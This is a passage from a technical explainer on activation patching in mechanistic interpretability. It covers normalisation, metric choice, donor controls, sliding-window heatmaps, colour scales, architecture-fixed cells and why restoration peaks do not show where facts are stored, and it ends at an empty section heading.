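Suppose a pair of prompts has a logit difference of 3 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. Restoring one head's clean output adds 6 to the logit difference, and restoring another's subtracts 1. Patching the first head therefore gives 4, a normalised effect of 1.2, and patching the second gives −3, an effect of −0.2. Both values are valid, although they fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The second head lowers the logit difference on the clean prompt, and patching only the first head overshoots the clean value because it leaves out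 that reduction.

For the same reason, a score of 1 doesn't prove that a circuit is complete. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a circuit with only half of the helpful components can appear to recover all of the model's performance, or more, if it leaves out the harmful ones.

Using probability as the metric can hide harmful components, because probability can't fall below 0. Zhang and Nanda tested this on GPT-2 small, which has two negative name movers. When they swapped the names in the corrupted prompt, the clean answer's average probability on that prompt was 0.03, so patching could lower that average by at most 0.03. The cut-off for detecting a negative head was a drop of 0.027. One negative name mover caused a drop of only 0.022 and went undetected, although both were detected with logit difference. When the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names instead, the clean answer's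 probability started at 0.0005, and neither head was detected with probability.

A value far outside the range may also mean that the two unpatched runs hardly differ. If the total effect is 0.1, a patch that moves the logit difference by 0.3 scores 3. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) drops prompt pairs with small denominators before normalising, which left 229 of 256 pairs in one task.

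Zhang and Nanda traced a very sharp peak to a small denominator in the metric. Stolfo and colleagues, studying arithmetic in GPT-J, had divided the rise in the right answer's probability by that answer's probability in the corrupted run. By this metric, a rise from 0.01% to 1% scores 99, but a rise from 10% to 50% scores only 4. Token replacement usually makes the corrupted probability tiny, so the division greatly magnified the differences between layers.

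### When a patch only damages the model

The logit difference can also mislead, because it rises when the wrong answer's logit falls as well as when the right answer's logit rises. The corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high score, so that score can fall the most when a patch disrupts the model and flattens its predictions. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this can produce a false positive. The table gives an invented example, in which the logit difference is the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability divided by the wrong answer's.

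| Run | "Paris" | "Rome" | Logit difference | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60% | 1.1% | 4 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 1.1% | 60% | −4 | 0 |
| Patch that brings in information about Paris | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Patch that disrupts the model | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.5 |

Both patches get the same colour, although the second makes "Paris" less likely than before. In noising, disruption makes the right answer less likely instead, and the cell looks like partial breakage.

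The obvious check is to plot the two answers separately. Log probabilities are safer than raw logits for this, because adding 1 to every logit changes the plotted values but not the predictions. In the example, "Paris" rises under the first patch and falls under the second.

However, a fall in the wrong answer's logit does not prove that a patch did damage. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) notes that some components may support the right option in a multiple-choice question by lowering the others. The paper therefore measures the change in the right option's logit relative to the change in the mean logit of all four options. This metric captures such components, but it can also give a high score to a patch that only flattens the predictions.

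An experiment in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) shows why both answers matter. The prompts redefine a familiar word, as in "small means big", and its usual meaning then competes with the new one. A neutral version of each prompt gives the same definition to a word with weak associations. Wang copied states from the neutral prompt into the original at the defined word, its new meaning, and the later question about the word. In five small models, this restored 92% to 106% of the margin lost to the competing meaning.

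Wang then patched in the state at the new meaning from a different item and left the other two patches unchanged. Recovery fell for every item tested. The mismatched patches still lowered the wrong answer's logit, so a plot of that logit alone would have made them look useful. But the right answer's logit fell much further than it had with the matching state.

### Patching from the wrong donor

Wang's substitution is a version of the shuffled-donor control, in which the patched state comes from an unrelated prompt. If that state works as well as the matching one, the effect doesn't depend on the information the experimenter meant to transfer.

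In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) study questions such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, where the unstated constraint is that the car has to be there. In Qwen3-14B, they copied the last token's state from a prompt that states the constraint into one that leaves it implicit. The log probability gap between the right answer and the tempting wrong one rose from 1.40 to 7.78. Damage that flattened the model's predictions would have shrunk the gap, so damage is an unlikely explanation. In prompts where the constraint no longer applied, the same patch changed the gap by only −0.84. They also list a shuffled-donor control in their methods, which would test whether the state has to come from the same scenario, but they give no result for it.

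Thavarasa and Sukumar report such a control. The matching donor flipped 96% to 100% of answers at the chosen layers, while in their main test case a state from an unrelated prompt flipped about 4%. They also count a flip only if the two candidate answers together keep at least 30% of the probability. In the Paris example, the informative patch would pass with 50% and the disruptive one would fail with 0.2%. Once they applied the rule, random vectors of matching size flipped only about 2% of answers.

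The conclusions a shuffled donor supports depend on what it still shares with the original. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, patched attention heads from prompts with ten examples of an abstract pattern into prompts with one. The shuffled donors changed only the words and kept the pattern. In Llama 3.1-8B, one group of heads raised accuracy on one of the patterns to 83% with either donor. This suggests that those heads carry the pattern largely independently of the words, and it is not a sign of damage. Wessel tested specificity separately, using randomly chosen heads outside the circuit. In Gemma 2-2B, patching these heads into a prompt with no examples gave an accuracy below 1%, compared with 56% for the circuit's heads.

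Random vectors are a weaker control than real states from another prompt. *RouteVerify* (2026) uses both, and scales each random change to the distance between the donor's activation and the one it replaces. It cautions that even when random vectors have little effect, the donor's effect may come from a structured replacement unrelated to correctness. Any well-formed state might have the same effect, and only a donor from another problem would reveal this.

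Selecting the best cells from a large grid can also mislead, because some random patches will look good by chance. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) repeats the selection in its control. It patches random activations into every head, ranks the heads by how well the patches work, and then patches the top heads together.

### How a sliding window turns one layer into a band

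Many heatmaps of MLP outputs are made by patching several adjacent layers at once. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses a window of five layers by default, and ten in an example heatmap for the Space Needle. With a window of three, the value at a layer comes from patching that layer and its two neighbours together.

Suppose only the MLP in layer 16 matters, and restoring its output has an effect of 0.6. A window of five layers then gives the following values.

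| Layer on the plot | Layers patched | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 11 to 15 | 0 |
| 14 | 12 to 16 | 0.6 |
| 15 | 13 to 17 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 14 to 18 | 0.6 |
| 17 | 15 to 19 | 0.6 |
| 18 | 16 to 20 | 0.6 |
| 19 | 17 to 21 | 0 |

The plot has a bright band from layer 14 to layer 18, although four of those five layers do nothing. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, such a band would cover more than a sixth of the model.

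The brightest cell can belong to a layer with no effect. If layers 14 and 18 each contribute 0.2 and layer 16 contributes nothing, only the window centred on layer 16 contains both contributors. The plot peaks there at 0.4, assuming the two effects add.

Restoring a window of layers jointly may not have the same effect as restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. Zhang and Nanda compared the two in GPT-2 XL, using factual prompts and patching MLP outputs at the last subject token. For a window of five, for example, they compared the summed effects of layers 2 to 6 with the effect of restoring those layers together, and assigned both results to layer 4. When they corrupted the prompts with noise and used probability as the metric, as in the original causal tracing work, joint restoration produced a higher peak in the middle layers than the summed effects did, for every window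 size.

| Window size | Joint peak divided by peak of summed single layers |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

Patching single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15. Across the other combinations of metric, corruption and window size, the peak from patching a window of layers together was typically at least 20% higher than the sum of their single-layer effects.

Zhang and Nanda suggest two explanations. Restoring several layers together may stop corrupted information from passing through the layers in between, which patching a single layer can't do. Or the layers may jointly perform a step that no single layer can perform.

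Measuring probability can also make the joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects, even when the layers don't interact. In the two-answer model, suppose the logit difference starts at −5 and two patches each add 2. Each patch alone raises the probability by about 4 percentage points, but together they raise it by 26. This can't be the whole explanation, since Zhang and Nanda also found gaps between the joint effect and the sum when they used the logit difference.

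A window is useful when a computation is spread over several layers and no single patch has much effect. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first and using windows only if those effects are small. A windowed result applies to the whole window, so the effect of restoring layers 14 to 18 together can't be attributed to layer 16 alone.

### What the colours hide

If the colour scale runs from 0 to 1 and clips values outside that range, a cell at −0.3 looks the same as one at 0, and a cell at 1.4 looks the same as one at 1. A head that works against the right answer then has the same colour as one with no effect.

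A diverging colour map avoids this by using, say, red for positive values, blue for negative ones and white in between. It works only if white means 0. Plotting software may fit the colour range to the data, for example from −0.2 to 1.0, and put white at the midpoint of 0.4. A cell that restores 40% of the total effect then looks neutral, while a cell at exactly 0 is two thirds of the way to full blue.

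Scaling each panel's colours separately hides differences in effect size between panels. In Zhang and Nanda's factual recall experiment, for example, the peak under noise was much larger than the peak under token replacement, but separate scales would make them equally red. A shared scale, however, can leave the weaker panel almost blank and hide a real pattern. Separate scales are fine for comparing where effects occur, provided each panel has its own numbered colour bar.

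One large cell can cause the same problem within a single panel. In GPT-2 XL, MLP patches have large effects in the first three layers, which Zhang and Nanda attribute to the first MLP's strong influence on the output regardless of the task. If those cells set the top of the scale, a peak a quarter that size in the middle layers will look faint. Omitting the early layers makes the peak easier to see, but authors should then note the omission in the caption.

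### What the plot has to state

A reader needs the metric and the exact answer tokens, the size of the total effect before normalisation, and the layers that each patch covers. The colour bar should show which value is neutral and whether any cells lie beyond its ends. It also helps to publish the numbers behind the colours. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend keeping all results in one large table, with a row for each patch and a column for each metric, and drawing several plots from it. For a comparison of two prompt pairs, part of the caption might read:

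Each cell shows the normalised effect of copying the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers from the clean run into the corrupted run, plotted at the middle layer. The metric is the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted answer, and the total effect is 8 for the first pair and 6 for the second. Both panels use the same colour scale, which runs from −1.2 to 1.2 with white at 0 and covers every cell. The clean answer's log probability rises in every cell above 0.3, as separate plots for the two answers show. When the copied states come from an unrelated prompt, no cell exceeds 0.05.

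## Patterns across layers and positions that any mechanism would produce

Some cells of a residual-stream heatmap have the same value whatever the model computes. Their values follow from the attention mask and from the fact that the network computes its prediction from a single state, so an experimenter can work them out before running anything. A reader who mistakes these cells for findings will conclude that information travels from the changed word to the answer in every heatmap, even one from an untrained network.

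### The cells that the architecture fixes

Take a clean and a corrupted prompt of equal length, with a logit difference that comes from the last token. Because of the attention mask, a state depends on the prompt up to its own position and on nothing after it:

$$h_i^{(l)} = F_i^{(l)}(x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_i$ are the tokens up to position $i$, and $F$ stands for whatever the trained network computes. The denoising grid then has to obey five rules:

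1. Every position before the first differing token is 0 at every layer. The prompts are the same up to there, so the patch replaces a state with an identical copy.
2. Every unchanged token is 0 at state 0, wherever it stands, because an embedding depends only on the token and its position.
3. If only one token differs, its cell at state 0 is 1. Restoring that embedding turns the corrupted input into the clean one.
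4. After the final layer, the last position is 1 and all others are 0, because the network computes the prediction from the last token's final state alone.
5. Patching every position at one layer gives 1, whichever layer it is. All later states depend only on the states at that layer, so the rest of the run repeats the clean run.

Noising has the same fixed values, with 1 meaning full breakage. Network A obeys all five rules. Changing only "Eiffel" gives the corrupted prompt "Brandenburg Tower stands in" and this denoising grid:

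| Position | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The architecture fixes the eight cells in the first and last columns, and the other sixteen depend on what the network does. If only "Tower" changes instead, the whole S1 row is also 0, because S1 then comes before the first difference. If both words change, no single patch at state 0 gives 1, but patching the two embeddings together does.

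With one changed token, the grid starts with a 1 at that token and ends with a 1 at the last token. The model has to carry the difference between those two positions, and the heatmap usually shows this as a bright path, though the path can fade in the middle if several positions share the information and none is enough alone. A reader can learn where the path moves, which here is from S1 to S2 in layer 1 and from S2 to E in layer 4.

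*From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) shows such a path in smaller models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The effect of patching a decisive token in the written reasoning fades in later layers, and at similar layers, patching the tokens just before the answer begins to have an effect. This crossover had to happen at some layer, so the informative result is that it happened at consistent layers across different cases and phrasings.

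*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) measures how information moves between token positions in a task where a model has to pick the description that belongs to a name. The corrupted prompt swaps the names. Patching the name tokens restored 0.93 of the preference for the right description at layer 12, 0.56 at layer 16 and nothing at layer 24. Patching a group of marker tokens restored less than 0.05 before layer 13 and more than half from layer 16. Patching names, markers and descriptions together restored at least 0.86 at every layer, as expected from a patch that covers nearly everything. The informative part is the handover from names to markers between layers 13 and 24, and a separate test that blocked connections between tokens pointed to the same layers.

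A heatmap that patches the state entering each layer leaves out the fixed final column, which would show the state after the last layer. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) includes such a heatmap for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. The position of the indirect object's name has a positive value in all twelve columns, which is possible because attention in the last layer can still read from it.

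The fixed cells are also an easy test of the code. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) describes a patching run on StableLM-2 1.6B that gave a recovery of about 1 at every layer, including the earliest, because an indexing error had inserted nearly final states everywhere. A value of 1 at the earliest layer can be correct, since restoring the only changed token gives exactly that. But a position can be bright at the embedding only if its token changed, and after the final layer only if it is the last position. So if a row is bright at every layer, either its position is last and its token changed, or the patch is broken.

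### What a bright late cell at the last token can mean

Meng and colleagues call the bright region in the late layers at the last token of their average map "unsurprising". Their discovery was the region in earlier layers, at the subject. Other papers have given the late-layer region more weight.

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) studied ambiguous words such as "bank" in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*. They swapped the state at one position between two contexts and measured what fraction of the ten most likely next tokens then matched those from the source context. In GPT-2 small, this overlap was 0.34 in early layers, about 0.78 in middle layers and about 0.97 in late layers. In two larger models, the overlap also ended at around 0.95. They conclude that late-layer differences "directly determine outputs".

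After the final layer, the architecture determines the effect of the swap. If the experimenters read the prediction from the swapped position, the overlap must be complete, and if they read it from a later position, the swap can't change anything. A late overlap near 1 therefore reflects where they read the prediction, and any mechanism would produce it. In the middle layers, the overlap for words with unrelated meanings ranges from 0.66 to 0.79 across the three models, which is more interesting because the architecture doesn't require it.

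The causal mask also makes some swaps pointless. In the example pair "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", "bank" comes before the sentences differ, so swapping its state would have no effect at any layer.

Their main argument doesn't depend on the late swaps. They found that in late layers the two states of an ambiguous word become more similar in direction while the predictions move further apart, and they infer that the states still contain the distinction. The final state must contain it, because the network computes two different predictions from that state.

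A bright late cell also does not show whether the state holds a finished answer. Suppose a network B works like network A except that the MLP in layer 2 does nothing, attention in layer 4 copies the complete subject from S2 to E, and the MLP in layer 5 looks up the fact there. The two networks have identical residual grids, whether one word changes or both. But state 4 at E holds the answer in network A, while in network B it holds only the subject, before the lookup.

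*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes a way to tell whether a model computes an answer at a position or copies it from elsewhere. The researchers asked a Llama model which weekday comes a certain number of days after another, and the answer appeared at the last token at around layer 18. They varied the number and the starting day separately. The number reached the last token at layer 15, and patching the starting day at its own token stopped changing the answer after layers 15 to 17. Both inputs therefore arrive before the answer does, which supports the view that the model computes the answer at the last token.

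A patch near the output also tends to have a larger effect because fewer layers remain to change or weaken what it inserted. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) makes this point about patching between prompts with short and long time horizons, and calls the growing effect "not itself evidence about temporal structure". It compares replacing the whole state with replacing only the direction in it that tracks the time horizon. In the models with the clearest trend, that direction accounted for much of the full effect in early and middle layers and a shrinking share in later ones. The direction's own effect kept rising with depth in all four Qwen models, while the full patch increasingly carried over other differences between the prompts, such as wording and length.

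### Dark cells and information that is still there

Patching all positions at a layer gives 1, so if patching one position gives 0, the answer must depend on something at another position in the same layer. Lincroft and colleagues state a common rule for these dark cells: if patching a state leaves the output unchanged, "the relevant information was encoded elsewhere". The rule is right that another position matters, but the patched state may well contain the information too.

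In network A, state 4 at S2 still contains the subject and the fact about Paris, but the cell is 0 because no later operation reads from S2. When both words change, state 0 at S1 contains half of the subject's name, and the cell is 0 because the other half is still wrong. For a name that spans several tokens, such as "Colosseum" in Lincroft and colleagues' example, a dark early cell is therefore weak evidence that the state lacks information about the subject. Patching all the name's tokens together avoids this problem.

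The rule works better for its intended purpose of helping a beginner follow one changed idea through a prompt. A safer version would be "From this layer on, this state is not enough to change the answer."

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) gives a real example of information that the model no longer uses. Huang and Chang trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in an image. A vision transformer cuts the image into tiles, treats each tile as a token, and adds a CLS token that collects information for the classification. Their clean image had two shapes, and the corrupted image was missing one of them.

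Restoring the tiles of the missing object changed the count from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. Restoring the CLS token changed it only in the final layers. Huang and Chang also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the count from individual states. In the final layers, the probes predicted it from the object tiles with over 90% accuracy, although patching those tiles no longer affected the answer.

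The architecture explains part of this. A vision transformer has no causal mask, so positions before the first difference can show an effect, but the other rules hold, with the CLS token taking the place of the last token. Patching the image tiles after the last of the twelve layers must therefore have zero effect. The effect ended earlier than the architecture requires, though. Patching the rectangle's activations from an image with four objects into a run on a version with only the rectangle raised the count from 1 to 2 at layers 6 to 8, counting from zero, and had no effect at layers 9 to 11. Attention could still have used the tiles after layers 9 and 10, but if it did, the count didn't change.

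The rectangle appeared in both versions of that image, so its embedding was the same in both and its cell had to start at 0. By the middle layers, its tiles contained some information about the other objects.

The CLS token was dark for a different reason. Probes could read the count from it with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, yet patching it there had no effect. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still writing information from the tiles into the CLS token at that stage. In a patched run, those tiles still come from the corrupted image, so they can overwrite the restored count.

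Zeros at positions before the prompts first differ are even less informative about what the model uses. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) uses prompts that name an entity and later assign it a value. If only the value changes, the entity's state is identical in both runs and its row is 0. That state can't contain the new value, but it can still serve as an address, a label that a later state uses to find the entity's value. The model might fail without it, but no patch between those two prompts would reveal this.

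### The first MLP in GPT-2

Heatmaps of MLP outputs in GPT-2 tend to have a bright spot at the first layer as a result of training. *Copy Suppression* (2023) cites earlier research on GPT-2 small, in which the first MLP's output often mattered more for the predictions than the embedding did. The model uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to turn final states into logits, which may leave part of the embedding to the first MLP.

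The test subtracted the embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP added its output. If later layers needed the original embedding, the model should have become worse at predicting text. Instead, its average loss over 3,000 documents fell very slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

Restoring the first MLP's output at a changed token is almost the same as restoring the token itself. If no other token changed, restoring the token gives a normalized score of exactly 1. A bright first layer at the subject therefore mostly confirms that the answer depends on the subject. Running the same patch on an unrelated task is an easy way to check whether any of the effect is specific to the original task.

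### A concentrated mechanism inferred from late patches

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from late residual patches in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way to a prompt with or without misleading additions. They tested it on multiple-choice questions that came with a suggested wrong answer, and patched between two models instead of two prompts. While Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, the base model without consistency training, processed a question, they replaced one of its states at the last token with the trained model's state.

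On questions that only the trained model answered correctly, one patch at layer 26 recovered 78% of the gain in accuracy. Layers 22 to 32 had the largest effects and early layers had little. Gautam and colleagues infer that the mechanism is "concentrated enough at the residual bus" for a single intervention to reproduce most of the effect. (The "bus" is the residual stream.)

If training doesn't change the embeddings or the final conversion to logits, a patch at the last token recovers 0% at the embedding and 100% after the final layer under any mechanism, so recovery has to rise somewhere in between. The 78% is a real finding because it means the last token's activation already contains most of the needed information with about a fifth of Gemma-3-4B's 34 layers remaining. But this would be equally true if twenty layers had each contributed a little.

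Gautam and colleagues did run controls:

- They compared the directions in which different training methods shift the activations with random directions of the same size and with the shift from ordinary fine-tuning. Three of the consistency methods produced similar shifts, and the controls did not. This is good evidence for a shared direction, but it doesn't show how many layers produce it.
- They added a method's direction at one layer and subtracted the resulting shift from the residual stream at a later layer. This removed essentially the whole effect. With both steps at the last token, no other result is possible, because the added vector can reach the output only through that token's later states.
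- They patched in states from a model trained with a fourth method, which had only a marginal effect. However, that method had hardly helped this model. The rate at which suggestions swayed its answers went from 0.520 to 0.524 on one test and from 0.436 to 0.418 on another, so its states had little improvement to pass on.

The paper's patching results cover only the residual stream. Patching individual attention and MLP outputs would test more directly whether a few layers produce most of the effect. The limitations section is more cautious than the paper's conclusion about concentration, and states that the analysis does not establish a complete causal mechanism.

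Patching positions other than the last token would also help. *Represented but misread* (2026) exchanged states between a base model and its fine-tuned version on a task about whether a human or an AI wrote a text. From layer 12 on, patching the positions after the text transferred the difference between the models. At layers 6 to 10, the difference was spread across positions, and patching only the instruction before the text transferred 34% to 48% of it when the states came from the fine-tuned model. An experiment limited to the last token would have missed the instruction's contribution and made the early layers look less important than they were.

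### Layer-to-layer changes and separate grids

Because the ends of the path are fixed, it helps to plot how much each cell differs from the one before it in the same row:

$$\Delta(l, i) = \text{cell}(l, i) - \text{cell}(l-1, i)$$

For the network A grid above, this gives −1 at S1 and +1 at S2 in layer 1, then −1 at S2 and +1 at E in layer 4. Every other value is 0, so the long bright stretches disappear and only the two attention steps remain. The lookup in layer 2 also disappears, because restoring S2 is enough both before and after it. A flat stretch therefore doesn't mean its layers are idle, and the size of a step doesn't measure the layer's share of the computation.

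In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), recovery at the last token rose most at layer 20, from 0.09 to 0.55, so the researchers then patched that layer's attention heads individually. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports a similar jump at layer 19, from about 0.05 to about 0.5, in a case study of one prompt pair. It is worth checking that such a jump also appears in the logit difference before drawing strong conclusions from it.

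Separate grids for attention and MLP outputs provide information that the residual grid lacks. Networks A and B have identical residual and attention grids, but the only 1 in the MLP grid is at S2 in layer 2 for network A and at E in layer 5 for network B. The temporal preference study also patched components separately, over 71 prompt pairs. The residual effect first appeared at layer 19, but the components with the largest effects were attention in layers 24 and 21 and the MLPs in layers 35 and 31.

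A steep rise near the output when patching the residual stream is not evidence that the last few layers produce most of the effect, because the late residual state contains everything that earlier layers have added. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies instructions not to use a certain word. Restoring the residual state from a prompt without the instruction had almost no effect up to layer 17. In cases where the model had obeyed, the same patch raised the word's probability by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27, the last layer. The paper concludes that layers 20 to 27 "carry the difference between compliance and violation", but patching any single layer's attention output changed the probability by at most 0.10.

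Another option is to split the positions into two groups, the last token and all the others. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) does this for prompts such as "Calculate: 12+34 =", patching one group at a time at a given layer. Patching both groups together would always transfer the other prompt's answer. The layers where patching the other tokens stops transferring that answer and patching the last token starts to do so therefore show when the last token has received the information needed for the answer.

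### Patching the wrong position as a control

A control is useful only if it could have come out differently. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) studies whether audio-language models use tone of voice, mainly by patching the answer position in a late layer. As a control, it patches the same position at layer 1, finds almost no effect, and concludes that the main result is "not a generic consequence of swapping hidden states". But nearly any model would show almost no effect at layer 1, because the answer position starts with the same embedding in both runs and has had little chance to take in anything from the audio after one layer.

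The same study patches all positions at the late layer, which sometimes shifts the output in the opposite direction. The paper treats this as further evidence for the answer position. But a complete swap between aligned inputs must reproduce the source run's output, so an opposite shift suggests the positions didn't line up or the swap was incomplete.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, use a control that can fail. They gave models a scrambled order of the days of the week and asked which day follows a given one. At the best layers of Gemma-31B, replacing the state at the day in the question with another day's state made the model answer with that other day's successor every time, compared with about 14% by chance. They then wrote the same state one token away from the day. This still changed the answer in roughly the first fifth of the network, but by a little under half the depth,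 only the patch at the day itself worked.

In the early layers, a patch at the day's token would look like evidence for that position, although patching a neighbouring position worked as well. David and Fomin tested the wrong position at two layers where the main patch worked, so their results place the change within a range of layers, not at an exact layer. They also inserted random vectors of matching size at the right position, and these changed the answer no more often than chance.

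The last token needs extra care in such comparisons. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) gave models prompts in which three boxes each contain an object and two boxes swap contents, then asked what one of the boxes now contains. To test whether the model works out all the new contents right after the swap or only when it needs an answer, they compared patching at the period after the swap instruction with patching at the colon after "Answer", where the prompt ends. Patching at the colon had the stronger effect, which they took as a sign that the model resolves the swap mainly when it answers.

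A late patch at the colon would have a larger effect than one at the period under either theory, because the colon is the last token. The limited effect of patching the period is more informative. If the model had stored all the new contents there, the patch should have changed the answers for all three boxes, but it affected only one. The boxes' first mentions can't hold the new contents because they come before the swap.

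Oh and Demberg also have evidence that doesn't depend on comparing the two positions. They traced which attention heads affect one another and found 38 out of 672 in Gemma2-9B that were enough for an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 0.34 for random sets of the same size. They then took one group of these heads and replaced only their attention patterns at the colon with those from a prompt where the answer was in a different place. This raised the logit of the object at that place in the original prompt by 6.79. In a control where the prompts differed only in their objects, the same intervention raised the logit of the other prompt's object by just 0.26. These heads appear to select which box to read from, which the strong effect at the colon could not have shown.

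## Why a restoration peak does not show where a fact is stored

Suppose a denoising heatmap for "The Space Needle is in downtown" has a restoration peak, a group of cells with a high normalised effect, at the last token of "Space Needle" in the middle layers. Many readers conclude that those layers store the location of the Space Needle. That conclusion takes several steps:

1. Restoring the state at this layer and position restores the answer.
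2. So the model retrieves the fact there.
3. So the weights there store the fact.
4. So those weights alone store it.

Activation patching changes a network's states and leaves its weights alone. A state is a vector that exists while the network processes one prompt, whereas the weights are fixed after training and stay the same for every prompt. A restoration peak therefore measures the effect of restoring a state, and does not show which weights store the fact.

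The verb "store" makes it easy to confuse information held in a state during one run with information contained in the weights. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) writes of a task where a model must notice a repeated token that patching "localizes where the model stores the match". The match exists only in that prompt, so a state can hold it during the run, but the weights can't contain it. When applied to a fact about the Space Needle, the same verb suggests something permanent. Zhao also warns that a successful patch doesn't prove that the patched variable is the only cause of the behaviour.

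### Two networks with the same peak

Network A looks up its fact in the layer 2 MLP at S2, the last subject token. Network B does not use that MLP and instead does the lookup in layer 5 at E, the end of the prompt.

Network B retrieves nothing at S2, but its residual grid has the same peak there as network A's because the later layers require only the subject's identity. Inferring retrieval from restoration is therefore wrong for network B.

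A grid of MLP outputs distinguishes the networks because its only 1 appears where the lookup happens. Another test is to restore a state at S2 while freezing the later MLPs at that token, holding their outputs at the values from the corrupted run. If the restored state acts through those MLPs, freezing them removes its effect.

| State restored at S2 | Network A | Network A, MLPs at S2 frozen | Network B | Network B, MLPs at S2 frozen |
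|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In network A, the restored state 1 contains the clean subject, but the frozen MLP in layer 2 still writes the fact about Berlin. State 2 already contains the fact about Paris, so freezing has no effect when that state is restored. In network B, the frozen MLPs did not contribute to the answer.

Freezing can also mislead. Suppose instead that the MLP in layer 2 of network B combines "Eiffel" and "Tower" into a single code for the landmark, and the lookup in layer 5 works only with that code. Freezing the MLPs at S2 now gives 0, 1 and 1, as in network A, although the lookup still happens at E. Freezing the MLPs at E instead would remove the peak at S2 in this version of network B but not in network A.

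### Restoring an answer without supplying the fact

In a real model, a patch can restore an answer that the patched state doesn't contain. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on invented countries and their capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". The model then completed that sentence almost perfectly but never gave the capital after "- Capital of X:". When they replaced the state just before the answer with the state from the sentence form, accuracy rose from 0.000 to 0.963. A random vector of the same size restored nothing.

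This would look like almost complete restoration on a heatmap, but it doesn't show that the patched state contains the capital. A state taken from one fact could also help the model retrieve another, even when the second fact involved a different relation. Jang and colleagues reproduced most of the effect by adding a single direction to the state, which gave an accuracy of 0.921. A direction derived from birth years, which can't contain any country's capital, worked nearly as well for capitals, at 0.910. The patch seems to enable the model to retrieve the fact from elsewhere.

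The two prompts in this experiment name the same country and differ only in how the question is asked. The result therefore doesn't apply directly to a peak at a corrupted subject, where the patch must supply some information about the subject.

Patching in a state from a prompt about another fact can show what kind of information a state supplies. If the state carries the fact or the subject's identity, the answer should change to the other prompt's answer. If the model still gives the original answer, the patch only made retrieval possible. (This test doesn't separate network A from network B, because the subject's identity is enough to change the answer in both.)

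*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) makes the same distinction for attention heads. The paper first disables a set of heads and restores their activations on the same prompt, at prompt positions and answer positions separately. It notes that this localisation "does not itself establish what state the component carries". A further experiment patches the heads between prompts that ask for different computations, to test whether the answer follows the source prompt.

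### What the original tracing experiment found

Much of the belief that a restoration peak shows where a fact is stored comes from Meng and colleagues' tracing experiment on GPT-2 XL. They used 1,000 factual statements that the model completed correctly, giving the right answer an average probability of 27.0%. Adding noise to the subject cut this to about 8.5%, a drop they report as a total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

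Restoring one state at the last subject token had its largest average effect at layer 15, where it raised the probability by 8.7 points, nearly half of the total effect. MLP and attention outputs were then restored separately to see which part of the layer was responsible. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so outputs from ten neighbouring layers were restored together. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP outputs and only 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

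The 6.6-point effect comes from restoring ten of the model's 48 layers together. It was also measured using noise to corrupt the prompt, and the MLP peak is much weaker when the corrupted prompt names another subject instead.

Meng and colleagues also ran the frozen-MLP test, which they call severing. They restored a state at the last subject token while holding the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention in the same way did not produce this difference between layers. The result matches network A and is much better evidence that the middle MLPs play a role than the residual peak alone, because idle MLPs at the subject, as in the first version of network B, could not have produced it.

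The result doesn't rule out the other version of network B, in which an MLP builds a code for the subject and the lookup comes later. Noise makes this version harder to exclude, because a model that can't recognise the subject has to identify it before retrieving anything about it. The greater importance of attention at the end of the prompt is only weak evidence against a late lookup by MLPs, since both toy networks have a bright attention cell at E.

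From these results, Meng and colleagues propose that each middle-layer MLP receives an encoding of the subject and outputs properties that the model has memorised about it. In their account, these outputs add up over several layers, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the last token. They locate the association in the middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token. They call this a hypothesis, and they conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well.

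### What a successful edit adds

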